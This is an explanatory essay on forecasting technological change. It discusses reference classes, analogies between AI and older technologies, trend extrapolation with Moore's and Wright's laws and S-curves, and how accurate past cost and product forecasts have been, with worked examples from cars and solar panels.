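Extrapolated growth curves and S-curves have both produced poor forecasts. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal output to technology and thought itself, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent, though he described this forecast as only notional. Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92 per cent and still rising.

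People who doubt that AI will transform society have their own favourite reference class. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. One of the study's examples is computer chips, which are also Kurzweil's favourite example of exponential progress. Both descriptions are accurate, because chips kept improving while companies needed more and more researchers to improve them.

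Fisher and Severini conclude that the wider dispute is mainly philosophical and may never be fully resolved. That seems right for a claim about the direction of all history, but too pessimistic for smaller claims. A forecast that a system will do a specific task at a specific cost within two years also depends on assumptions, but anyone can check it when the time is up.

A forecaster can make the choice of reference class less arbitrary by writing down the rule for including cases before looking at how they ended, and by basing that rule on features that plausibly caused the outcome. If several classes still seem reasonable, the forecaster should report the results from each side by side. If the forecast changes from 5 to 50 per cent depending on the class, it is very uncertain, and averaging the two figures would hide that.

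### Comparing AI with older technologies

Scholars and executives have called AI the new printing press, the new electricity and the new steam power. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, object that such comparisons suggest something big without identifying the property the two technologies share. Comparing AI with the printing press could be a claim about how widely information spreads, how old authorities lose influence or how fast a culture changes. The comparison between cars and bicycles in 1900 also failed to identify the shared property.

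The three researchers, who work at Google, would replace "AI is the new X" with answers to three questions:

- At what site, or area of human activity, does the technology act?
- By what logic does it organise things there?
- Through what technical mechanism does it do so?

One of their examples is finding information. An index and a search engine use different mechanisms but the same logic, since both point the reader to a source. A language model serves the same purpose with a different logic, because it produces an answer from statistical patterns in a large body of text. Someone who expected chatbots to affect readers as search engines did would therefore be relying on their shared purpose, even though the two work differently.

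They also separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. They count the ability to produce thousands of identical texts as a structural consequence of printing, and the split in the Catholic Church as a contingent one, because the split also needed translators and princes who protected the reformers. Forecasters have more reason to expect structural consequences than contingent ones to recur wherever the mechanism does.

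The distinction between structural and contingent consequences is not always easy to apply. The historian Adrian Johns argues that early printed copies of the same book often differed, and that printers and booksellers had to work to make texts reliable because the press did not do so automatically. If he is right, even the standard example of a structural consequence was partly contingent. Qadri and colleagues accept that people can disagree about which consequences are structural. They designed the framework to help governments and designers, and have not tested whether it makes forecasts more accurate.

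*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) makes a better case for historical comparison than the toy argument does. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear technology. These works acknowledge that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is mostly software, is developed mainly by private companies, and has uses across the economy. Hatz argues that the comparison can still help because some ways of using it do not require the cases to be very similar.

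A historical analogy can suggest mechanisms that a forecaster might have missed. Stafford and colleagues combined ideas from the nuclear arms race with ideas from patent races. In their model, spending more on safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project, and concluded that a leading AI developer could not count on a long lead in which to work on safety. Neither result shows what will happen with AI, but each gives a forecaster something specific to look for.

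The comparison can also widen the range of outcomes people consider. Between 1944 and 1951, officials and scientists seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, which would have sounded naive a few years earlier. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve America's lead. A forecaster who knows this history may give a little more weight to the possibility that a shock will lead to drastic political proposals, and that rivals will reject them.

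A forecaster can also learn from the differences between the cases. Several of the works compare advanced chips to uranium, since both are physical inputs that governments might control. But chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to releasing a trained model that anyone can copy.

Hatz's sample probably makes the nuclear analogy look more useful than it is. She included only works that drew on the nuclear case for insights about AI and made recommendations, so people who the considered the comparison and abandoned it would mostly be missing. Her review is good evidence that analogies generate ideas, but she asked what the analogy is good for and did not score any predictions, so the review doesn't show how often those ideas turn out to be right.

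A single historical case can refute a claim that something is impossible. Early cars were noisy, expensive and unreliable, but cars still became important, so a machine with those flaws can matter. This is a legitimate use of the toy argument, but it shows only that the probability of such a machine mattering is above zero.

### An early car and an early chatbot

The table compares the American car of about 1900 with ChatGPT in late 2022 on features that could affect how far each would spread. A binding constraint is the one limit that keeps a technology from wider use. Complements are the other things people need before the technology is useful.

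| Feature | Car, about 1900 | ChatGPT, late 2022 | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of improvement | Better engines and parts, then cheaper manufacture | More computing power and data, better training methods | Early faults may not last |
| Binding constraint | Price and reliability | Reliability, since the basic version was free | Better reliability can open new uses |
| Complements needed | Good roads, fuel supplies, mechanics | Almost none for casual use; for work, access to documents and a way to check answers | The largest effects may have to wait for complements |
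| Physical limits | Energy in fuel, wear on parts, space on roads | Supply of chips and electricity, perhaps of text to learn from | Very little |

The inference about early faults still holds because, with both cars and chatbots, people could name what was likely to improve the product. But it does not show how fast they would improve. Making a better car meant redesigning and building a heavy machine, while a company can improve a chatbot for every user at once by replacing the model on its own computers.

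The price inference mostly fails. Ford's cheap car reached millions of people who couldn't afford one before, but anyone with an internet connection and an account could try ChatGPT in its first week in the places where OpenAI offered it, so there was no mass of ordinary users waiting for a cheaper version. Falling costs still matter for heavier uses, because a system that works on a problem for hours needs far more computing than one that writes a paragraph.

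Reliability is the closest match, and it is relational in Gentner's sense. A car journey fails if any essential part breaks on the way, and a long piece of work fails if a chatbot makes one serious mistake that nobody corrects. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each succeeds independently. If each step is 95 per cent reliable, the whole task succeeds 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A small gain in the reliability of each part or step can therefore make a car or chatbot practical for a new purpose.

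The analogy between cars and chatbots is weaker when something goes wrong. A driver knows when the engine has stalled, but a false answer from a chatbot can look exactly like a true one. Qadri and colleagues think this problem is partly built in, because a language model blends its sources before it produces an answer, and links added afterwards do not fully restore the connection between the answer and its sources. If checking an answer takes as long as doing the work, even a chatbot that is usually right saves no time. A forecaster would therefore need to track how long checking takes as well as the error rate, which the history of the car would not have suggested.

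The history of cars is also a poor guide to how quickly ChatGPT would spread. Cars took about two decades to become common in America, partly because factories had to build each one and governments had to improve the roads. ChatGPT's users already had phones, computers and internet connections, so casual use could spread much faster than car ownership did. Use in offices and hospitals might still be slow, because organisations had to decide which documents to share with the system and who would check its work.

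The last row of the table helps least because, as Evans noted, nobody knows the limits of language models the way people knew the limits of earlier machines. Fisher and Severini report one possible limit, which the economist Daron Acemoglu proposed in 2024. He argued that where there is no good measure of the right outcome, models will mostly learn by copying people and so will not do better than them. This is more useful than a comparison with cars because forecasters can test it. If he is right, models should surpass people sooner in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers, than in management.

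For the speed of improvement, which the car's history cannot supply, a forecaster has to measure the chatbots themselves.

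## How is a trend in capability extrapolated?

Trend extrapolation means measuring what a technology could do at several past dates, working out how fast it improved, and assuming that it will keep improving at about that rate for a while. The forecaster doesn't have to decide whether the current product is a toy. The method has eight steps:

1. Choose a measure of what the technology does, rather than a feature of one product.
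2. Find the best value that anyone had achieved at each date.
3. Plot the logarithm of those values against time.
4. If the points lie close to a straight line, calculate the yearly rate of improvement from its slope.
5. State the threshold that a new use requires.
6. Calculate when the line reaches the threshold.
7. Attach a range of error.
8. Look for limits that could bend the line.

### Choosing the measure

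Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, studied more than a century of progress in storing, moving and converting energy. Each of their measures divides a useful output by something designers try to limit, such as weight or cost. One measure of storage is watt-hours per kilogram, the energy a device can hold for its weight. It applies to lead-acid batteries, lithium batteries and flywheels, so the record can be continued when one kind of device replaces another.

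A single device often stops improving while technology for the same function continues to improve. For example, alternating-current power lines showed signs of levelling off, but newer high-voltage direct-current lines continued the overall trend. Someone who had tracked only the older lines would have forecast an end to progress.

Koh and Magee fitted their trends to the highest value in each period, so poor products don't lower the trend line. But the best device on one measure may not be the best on another. In 2005 lithium batteries held the most energy per kilogram, while lead-acid batteries, a nineteenth-century technology, still held the most per dollar. An aircraft designer and someone storing electricity in a basement would therefore need different trends. For AI systems, one possible measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete.

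A measure can also stop capturing what makers are trying to improve. Engine power per dollar hardly rose in the sixty years before Koh and Magee wrote. This was the only clear sign of levelling off among the 14 energy and information measures they had studied. They suspect that engine makers were spending money on lower noise, cleaner exhaust and better fuel economy, which the measure doesn't include. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had a similar problem with television sets, which became much better while the records gave only their price.

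All these measure capability and not adoption, as Magee (2007) stresses in slides on the method.

### From a rate to a date

On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage gains take up equal distances, so steady percentage growth makes a straight line. When Koh and Magee plot battery progress on an ordinary graph, almost all of it seems to have happened since about 1970, because the earlier gains are too small to see. On a logarithmic graph, the improvement is fairly even from the 1880s onwards. Steady percentage growth accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in energy per kilogram, compared with 67 per cent for a straight line on the ordinary graph. Koh and Magee warn, however, that the two fits are hard to compare exactly.

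The rates differ widely between technologies. Energy stored per kilogram grew by 2.8 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 25 years. The number of calculations a machine could do per second grew by 36.8 per cent a year, which doubles it in about two years. Both trends are exponential, so a forecaster learns very little from knowing only that a trend is exponential.

With a yearly rate g and a fixed threshold, the catch-up formula for disk drives shortens to:

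T = ln(threshold ÷ current value) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Suppose an aircraft designer in 2005 needed a battery holding 400 watt-hours per kilogram, when the best held 190. If that figure grew by 2.8 per cent a year, it would reach 400 after 27 years, in 2032. Koh and Magee give the rate as 2.8 per cent plus or minus 0.4, which puts the date between about 2029 and 2036.

That range is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty about the past slope. It leaves out the chance that a lucky discovery or a slow decade will move batteries off the trend line.

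### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost or performance changes by a steady percentage with time. For cost, the formula is:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. A μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year.

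Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience instead of time:

p(x) = p₁ × x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production (the number of units everyone has made so far), p₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly makers learn. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For example, if b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent.

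The two laws are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily. If cumulative production rises by 30 per cent a year and b is 0.32, Wright's law implies that the cost falls by 8 per cent a year, the same kind of steady decline that Moore's law describes. Their forecasts differ when the growth of production changes. If yearly output in this example then stays flat for ten years, Moore's law still predicts a 57 per cent fall in cost over the decade, but Wright's law predicts only 32 per cent.

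Such cases seem to be uncommon in the historical data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from both laws and finds that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size, though Wright's law was slightly more accurate. But anyone using Wright's law to predict a cost in 2040 must also predict how many units companies will make by then. The law also doesn't establish whether higher production lowers costs or lower costs raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

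If prices fall because manufacturers gain experience, then whether a product gets cheaper depends on how many are sold, not on how serious its use is.

### How wrong the forecast could be

Farmer and Lafond wanted a forecast that came with a tested range of error. They began with Moore's law and added chance, in what statisticians call a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock. K is the standard deviation of the shocks, or their typical size. A K of 0.10 means that in an ordinary year the cost is about 10 per cent above or below what the drift alone would give.

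Someone who fits a straight line through the data treats each year's departure from it as temporary, while a random walk model treats it as lasting. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20 per cent this year, a forecaster using a random walk starts next year's forecast from the higher price rather than the old line. Later shocks add to earlier ones, so the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it goes.

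The estimate of the drift is surprisingly simple:

μ = (last y − first y) ÷ m

Here m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The values between the first and last points cancel out, so only those two affect the slope, although all the points help to estimate K. Starting the record in an unusual year will therefore distort the slope.

Farmer and Lafond then worked out how large the error should be after τ years. If E is the error in the forecast of y, the average value of (E ÷ K)² is:

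(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The first τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, and no amount of past data can remove it. The τ² ÷ m comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. More data shrinks this term. It equals the first term when the forecast covers as many years as the past record, and exceeds it for longer forecasts. The fraction at the front accounts for having to estimate K as well, and it is close to one unless the record is short.

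For a K of 0.10, the formula gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes in the record | 16 changes | 33 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × or ÷ 1.17 | × or ÷ 1.12 | × or ÷ 1.11 |
| 5 | × or ÷ 1.6 | × or ÷ 1.3 | × or ÷ 1.3 |
| 10 | × or ÷ 2.2 | × or ÷ 1.5 | × or ÷ 1.5 |
| 20 | × or ÷ 4.1 | × or ÷ 2.1 | × or ÷ 1.8 |

If a forecast based on five yearly changes gives $100 in ten years' time, the actual figure could easily be $220 or $45. Extending the record from 5 changes to 16 makes a large difference, but extending it further to 33 makes little.

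These predicted errors are still somewhat too small. When Farmer and Lafond checked the model against past forecasts for 53 technologies, the average squared error was about twice what the simple formula predicted. Shocks in consecutive years tend to go in the same direction, so they do not cancel out as quickly as independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this, which makes the typical predicted error about 1.4 times as large on the logarithmic scale.

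They also found that fast-improving technologies are less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. K is typically about 0.10 for a technology that improves by 10 per cent a year and 0.40 for one that improves by 50 per cent. A forecaster with only a few data points can use this relation to estimate roughly how noisy a new technology's progress will be.

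Farmer and Lafond's main example was the solar panel. Its price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, with a K of 0.15, and had reached $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15. With the larger shocks included, the 95 per cent range runs from about $0.02 to $1.13, and they put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent.

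The same method can estimate the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another at a given date. Suppose that in 2013 a rival technology cost a third as much as solar panels and that its price would never change. If the price of solar panels falls by 10 per cent a year, the trend reaches the rival's price after 11 years, in 2024. That date alone is a poor summary of the forecast, because the formula gives solar panels about a 10 per cent chance of being cheaper by 2018, an even chance in 2024 and a 72 per cent chance in 2030.

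Extrapolation only works if there is a trend. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because the data did not reliably show improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They separately discuss coal, whose price fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend.

### Ceilings

A trend may also follow an S-curve and level off. The most common version is the logistic curve:

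y(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the turning point, when y has reached half its ceiling and growth begins to slow. Knowing L for a new technology would be very useful, but the early data contain almost no information about it.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the reason. On a logistic curve, y grows each year at a rate of k × (1 − y ÷ L). While y is small compared with L, the part in brackets is close to 1, and the curve is almost the same whatever L is. The following table shows three technologies that all start at 1 with a k of 0.3:

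| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 30 | 99 | 890 | 8,103 |

In year 5, the technologies with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 differ in capability by 3 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 30, the one with the higher ceiling is nine times as capable.

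The problem remains even if the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, assumes this and only a little measurement error, but still considers it hopeless to find the ceiling from the far left end of the curve. In reality nobody knows the exact shape. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows. Even perfect measurements of the first half would not help to find the ceiling of such a curve.

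The estimate of the ceiling becomes reliable only later. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports a simulation study of 40,000 fits in which, if the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by 10 per cent, the forecast of the ceiling is within 20 per cent of the true value 95 times in 100. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but by then the technology is halfway to its limit. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) likewise notes that the fit becomes certain only after most of the development has happened. According to *Forecasting* (2020), some people do not trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint.

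S-curves fitted to early data also tend to level off too soon and too low. Modis, who had fitted at least 15,000 S-curves, found that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow. He usually makes several fits and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, but even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues found a similar bias when they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic. At each date before the real turning point, the fitted curve put the turning point close to that date.

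Sandberg and colleagues use oil as their historical example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a related curve to predict that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but it passed that record in 2018 after companies learned to extract oil from shale. World production was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, despite many papers predicting an imminent peak. A new technology should be harder to predict than oil, which is finite and has plentiful data.

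Koh and Magee go further, arguing that S-curves are the wrong shape for capability. They accept S-curves for the spread of a particular device, which has to slow once most possible buyers own one. But a function such as storing energy can keep improving as new devices replace old ones, and they saw little sign of levelling off in more than a century of data. Modis partly agrees, since he expects S-curves to follow one another, each beginning roughly where the last one ends. Over a long enough period, a series of these curves can look like a steady exponential. The forecaster then has to judge whether a successor will arrive in time to continue the trend.

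Some trends have a limit that is known in advance. For example, no engine can turn more than 100 per cent of the energy in its fuel into motion. The best steam engines had reached about 40 per cent by 2000, and Koh and Magee estimate that the efficiency of engines had grown by about 1.3 per cent a year. At that rate, efficiency would pass 100 per cent in about 70 years, but the laws of thermodynamics mean that growth must slow well before then.

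A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can still be fairly confident about when a technology will reach a threshold just above its current value, but the ceiling matters more for higher thresholds. In the table, a buyer who needs a value of 15 will wait between 9 and 9.5 years with any of the three technologies. A buyer who needs 200 will wait about 18 years if the ceiling is 1,000 and forever if it is 100.

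### A test on car prices

American car prices illustrate the method with a product that was at first a rich person's toy. Raff and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry*, collected more than 11,000 prices and specifications for cars on sale in alternate years from 1906 to 1940. In 1993 dollars, the average model cost $52,640 in 1906, $44,242 in 1914, $24,875 in 1918 and $16,565 in 1940.

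These figures allow a hindcast, in which a forecaster pretends not to know what happened after a certain date. The table extends the trend from four different periods to 1940:

| Data used | Yearly change | Forecast for 1940 | Compared with $16,565 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 to 1914 | −2.1% | $25,100 | 1.5 times too high |
| 1910 to 1914 | +2.6% | $87,200 | 5.3 times too high |
| 1914 to 1918 | −13.4% | $1,050 | 16 times too low |
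| 1906 to 1918 | −6.1% | $6,300 | 2.6 times too low |

A forecaster in 1914 who used all eight years of prices would have expected the average car to cost $40,600 in 1918, which was 63 per cent too high, and $25,100 in 1940. A forecaster who used only the previous four years would have thought that cars were getting more expensive. In 1918, a forecaster who used only the most recent prices would have predicted a price of a little over $1,000.

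The two forecasts based on four years are the worst, because unusual price changes can take up almost all of a short period. But the longest period did not give the best forecast. After 1918 the average price fell by 1.8 per cent a year, close to the rate from 1906 to 1914, so the forecast made in 1914 missed a sudden drop but was otherwise nearly right. The twelve-year trend included that drop and was therefore too steep.

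With Farmer and Lafond's formula, all of them could have seen how uncertain their forecasts were. Applied to the prices from 1906 to 1914, the basic version gives a 95 per cent range for 1918 of about $22,000 to $75,000, and the actual price was just inside it. Applied to all the prices up to 1918, it gives a range for 1940 of about $550 to $73,000, which contains the actual price but is too wide to be much use. The prices from 1914 to 1918 include only two changes, and the formula needs at least four to give a typical error.

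Part of the drop in real car prices between 1914 and 1918 reflected wartime inflation, which raised other prices while car prices lagged behind. On Raff and Trajtenberg's index for cars of constant quality, prices fell by 40 per cent after inflation but by only 11 per cent in the dollars of the day. Anyone who extended the inflation-adjusted trend to 1940 was assuming, probably without noticing, that car prices would keep lagging behind other prices for another 22 years. Cars on the market also became smaller between 1914 and 1918. Raff and Trajtenberg say that the cause of the drop is not yet established, though Ford's introduction of mass production at the end of 1913 is a plausible candidate.

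Average prices can mislead when products change in size and power. The average car of 1914 was much larger and more powerful than that of 1906, so the price of a comparable car had fallen by more than it seemed. To allow for this, Raff and Trajtenberg estimated how price varied with a car's length, its engine and mechanical parts such as the brakes and clutch. They then calculated how much the price of a car with the same features changed each year.

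By this measure, the price of a car of constant quality fell from $52,640 in 1906 to $8,107 in 1940. It dropped by about 5 per cent a year, halving every thirteen years. Raff and Trajtenberg attribute about 60 per cent of the decline to cheaper manufacturing and 40 per cent to better design, but they advise treating that split with caution.

Extrapolating the quality-adjusted prices to 1940 would have given forecasts of about $900 and $700, roughly a tenth of the true figure, even though these prices look much better suited to extrapolation. They fell by 11 per cent a year from 1906 to 1914 and by 12 per cent a year from 1914 to 1918, so either period would have given nearly the same slope. After 1918 the decline slowed to less than 2 per cent a year, and there is little sign in the prices up to that date that it would. Choosing a better measure removes one source of error, but a forecaster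 still can't tell from it when a burst of progress will end.

The forecaster also needs a threshold, and for cars an obvious one is income. In 1906, American output per person, a rough guide to average income, was $336 a year. No new car cost that little, and the average model cost nearly ten times as much. By 1940, output per person was $754, and 59 models cost no more than that.

However, most families could buy a cheaper model before the average one became affordable. Raff and Trajtenberg think the mass market appeared when the price of a car fell to about $500 in the money of the time. The average price fell from $3,290 in 1906 to $1,611 in 1940, and at that rate it would have reached $500 in the mid-1990s. But Ford was selling the Model T for less than $500 by the mid-1910s.

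The average is so misleading here because Raff and Trajtenberg had no sales figures and had to count every model equally. The Model T, which hundreds of thousands of people bought, counts for no more than a limousine that sold a few dozen. They say that weighting prices by sales would show a much larger fall between 1914 and 1918. By 1922 to 1924, Ford's own quality-adjusted index was less than half the index for all models. The price of the cheapest car that worked would have been a better guide to when ordinary families would start driving.

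## How accurate have extrapolated trends been?

Extrapolated costs have been accurate enough to be useful ten or even twenty years ahead, as long as the forecaster gave a wide range. Predictions about which products would appear and how people would use them have been much less accurate. Most of the evidence on costs comes from technologies that survived and kept improving, so it applies less to a new toy than to an established product.

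### Hindcasts across many technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws for predicting cost on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using cost and production records that covered 10 to 39 years. For many past dates, the researchers used only the data available by then to forecast later costs. They scored the forecasts by ratio, so predicting twice the true cost counted as the same size of error as predicting half of it.

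Wright's law, based on cumulative production, did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that used only the current year's production did worse over short periods, and one that used both current and cumulative production did worse over long ones. The researchers dropped a law that combined time with cumulative production because it matched past data well but forecast badly. A formula with more terms can fit accidents of the past that will not recur. In a later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the small advantage of Wright's law seemed to come mainly from the longest forecasts, of which there were few.

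Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The most predictable products included beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium. A forecaster therefore learns more from checking how steady a technology's past trend has been than from looking for the best law.

Farmer and Lafond tested the random-walk version of Moore's law with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only six years of data and extended up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast and shrank with longer records, roughly as their adjusted formula predicts. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

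Both teams also published forecasts for solar power that we can now check. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. They forecast about two-thirds of that, or 4 cents, for industrial systems. The International Renewable Energy Agency later estimated the world average for new large solar farms in 2020 at 5.7 cents, above the 4-cent forecast but well inside the error range.

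Farmer and Lafond's method, applied to their data up to 2013, gives a central forecast of $0.27 per watt for solar panels in 2024, with a 95 per cent range of $0.06 to $1.24. Panels were selling in China for about $0.10 per watt by the end of 2024. That price is within the range, but the top of the range is about 20 times the bottom, so most plausible prices would have been too.

Their extrapolation of solar energy's growth did much worse. They calculated that solar could supply 20 per cent of energy consumption by 2027 if past growth continued, though they warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2024 solar supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. They contrasted their figure with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16 per cent of electricity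 by 2050. The agency's figure will probably turn out to be too low. Researchers have tested trends in adoption much less than trends in cost, and Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* lists a study of the predictability of adoption as work in progress.

Fewer studies have tested forecasts of capability. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the later counts up to 2018 fell within their forecast range, but four years is a short test after 44 years of data. The review also reports that, in a test on aircraft, Moore's law and a logistic curve forecast less accurately than a model in which technologies affect each other's progress.

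*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used about 1.74 million product listings to track the best electronic components on sale each year. It examined 29 capabilities closely and counted a gain of more than about 26 per cent as a substantial advance. Such advances came in bursts, 78 per cent of which lasted only one year. The first year of a burst supplied, on average, 79 per cent of the improvement over three years.

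Progress in these components therefore tends to come in jumps. A capability that doubles in one jump every seven years improves by an average of 10 per cent a year, but a smooth trend line could be several years off in predicting when it will reach a threshold. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities. Adding 20 measures of the market, such as competition between manufacturers, did not improve on forecasts from the past record alone. They had no data on sales or on what buyers valued, which might have helped more.

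### Technologies missing from the tests

Technologies with long data series are mostly those that people kept making and improving. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of price and production data. 3D television would not have qualified, because the last big manufacturers stopped making it after about seven years.

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil, corn and refined cane sugar. Refined cane sugar had been one of the most predictable products in the earlier test. They chose what to drop by looking at each technology's complete record, which a forecaster partway through that record could not have done. They got similar results when they repeated their test on random halves of the remaining technologies, but every half came from the same selected group.

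M'Hamdi and Jeong also included only measures that had changed enough, and 722 of the 907 they considered qualified. In each study, about a fifth of the candidates were therefore excluded.

The 53 technologies are also unrepresentative of the economy. Thirty-nine are chemicals or metals, and the chemical prices come largely from a book published in 1972. Those records stop before the oil crisis of 1973, which raised the cost of making many chemicals, so longer records might have contained more broken trends.

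This selection matters a great deal for a new gadget but little for a bulk chemical that companies will almost certainly still be making in ten years. Suppose a gadget has a 70 per cent chance of reaching a certain price within ten years if companies keep making it, but there is only a 40 per cent chance that they will. Its overall chance of reaching the price is 28 per cent. The hindcasts help to estimate the 70 per cent chance, but not the chance that companies will keep making the gadget.

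### Models and experts

Jing Meng and colleagues compared extrapolation with expert judgment in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They studied nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (machines that make hydrogen from water). They used four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws to forecast 2019 costs from various past dates, then compared the results with experts' survey forecasts. The forecasts extended no more than ten years ahead, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary.

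Each forecast included a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, a research institute that took part.

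The experts seem to have been overconfident. Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030 and found that the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. By 2019, for example, solar electricity already cost less than the lowest estimate for 2030 that energy experts had given in 2009 and 2010.

Model and expert forecasts both overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market changes sped up progress across the energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, because the same policies affected several technologies at once.

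Some forecasts have been too optimistic, so it would be a mistake to correct every forecast for pessimism. Farmer and Lafond found that their longest forecasts were slightly too optimistic. They also cite evidence that, for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were about a third of the true figure.

Experts may do better if asked instead to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues collected these ratings, then used past data on technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected costs overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. The method still needs to be tested on a technology whose costs nobody knows yet. It could be useful for toys,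 which usually lack a long price record but have designs that engineers can examine.

### Scored collections of old forecasts

People often want to know whether a product will exist at all, and there is no trend to extrapolate for that question. Most of the evidence on the accuracy of such predictions comes from collections of old forecasts scored later.

The historian George Wise (1976) examined 1,556 predictions that Americans had made in public between 1890 and 1940. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Experts did only slightly better than other people, and predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

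In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought were very likely by the end of the century. Judges recruited by Richard Albright (2002) found that fewer than half had appeared by then, but they counted about 80 per cent of the computing and communications forecasts as correct. The list included two-way pocket phones, which were common by 2000, and artificial moons to light large areas at night, which nobody had built.

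Albright thought the computing forecasts did well because computers and communications had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, a trend already visible in the 1960s. This is some of the best evidence that a trend can help to predict products as well as prices, at least in broad terms. Someone who expected computers to keep getting cheaper could reasonably predict home computers without knowing who would sell them or how people would use them. But Albright offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on one list of forecasts.

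Fye and colleagues (2013) scored a wider collection of technology forecasts, judging whether each event had happened separately from when it happened. Quantitative methods, which include trend extrapolation, were best at predicting when. Expert forecasts were the most likely to describe something that eventually happened. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones, and forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest.

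All these scores depend on how the judges read the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that he could learn little from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline forecast for comparison, so he could not tell how hard the forecasts had been.

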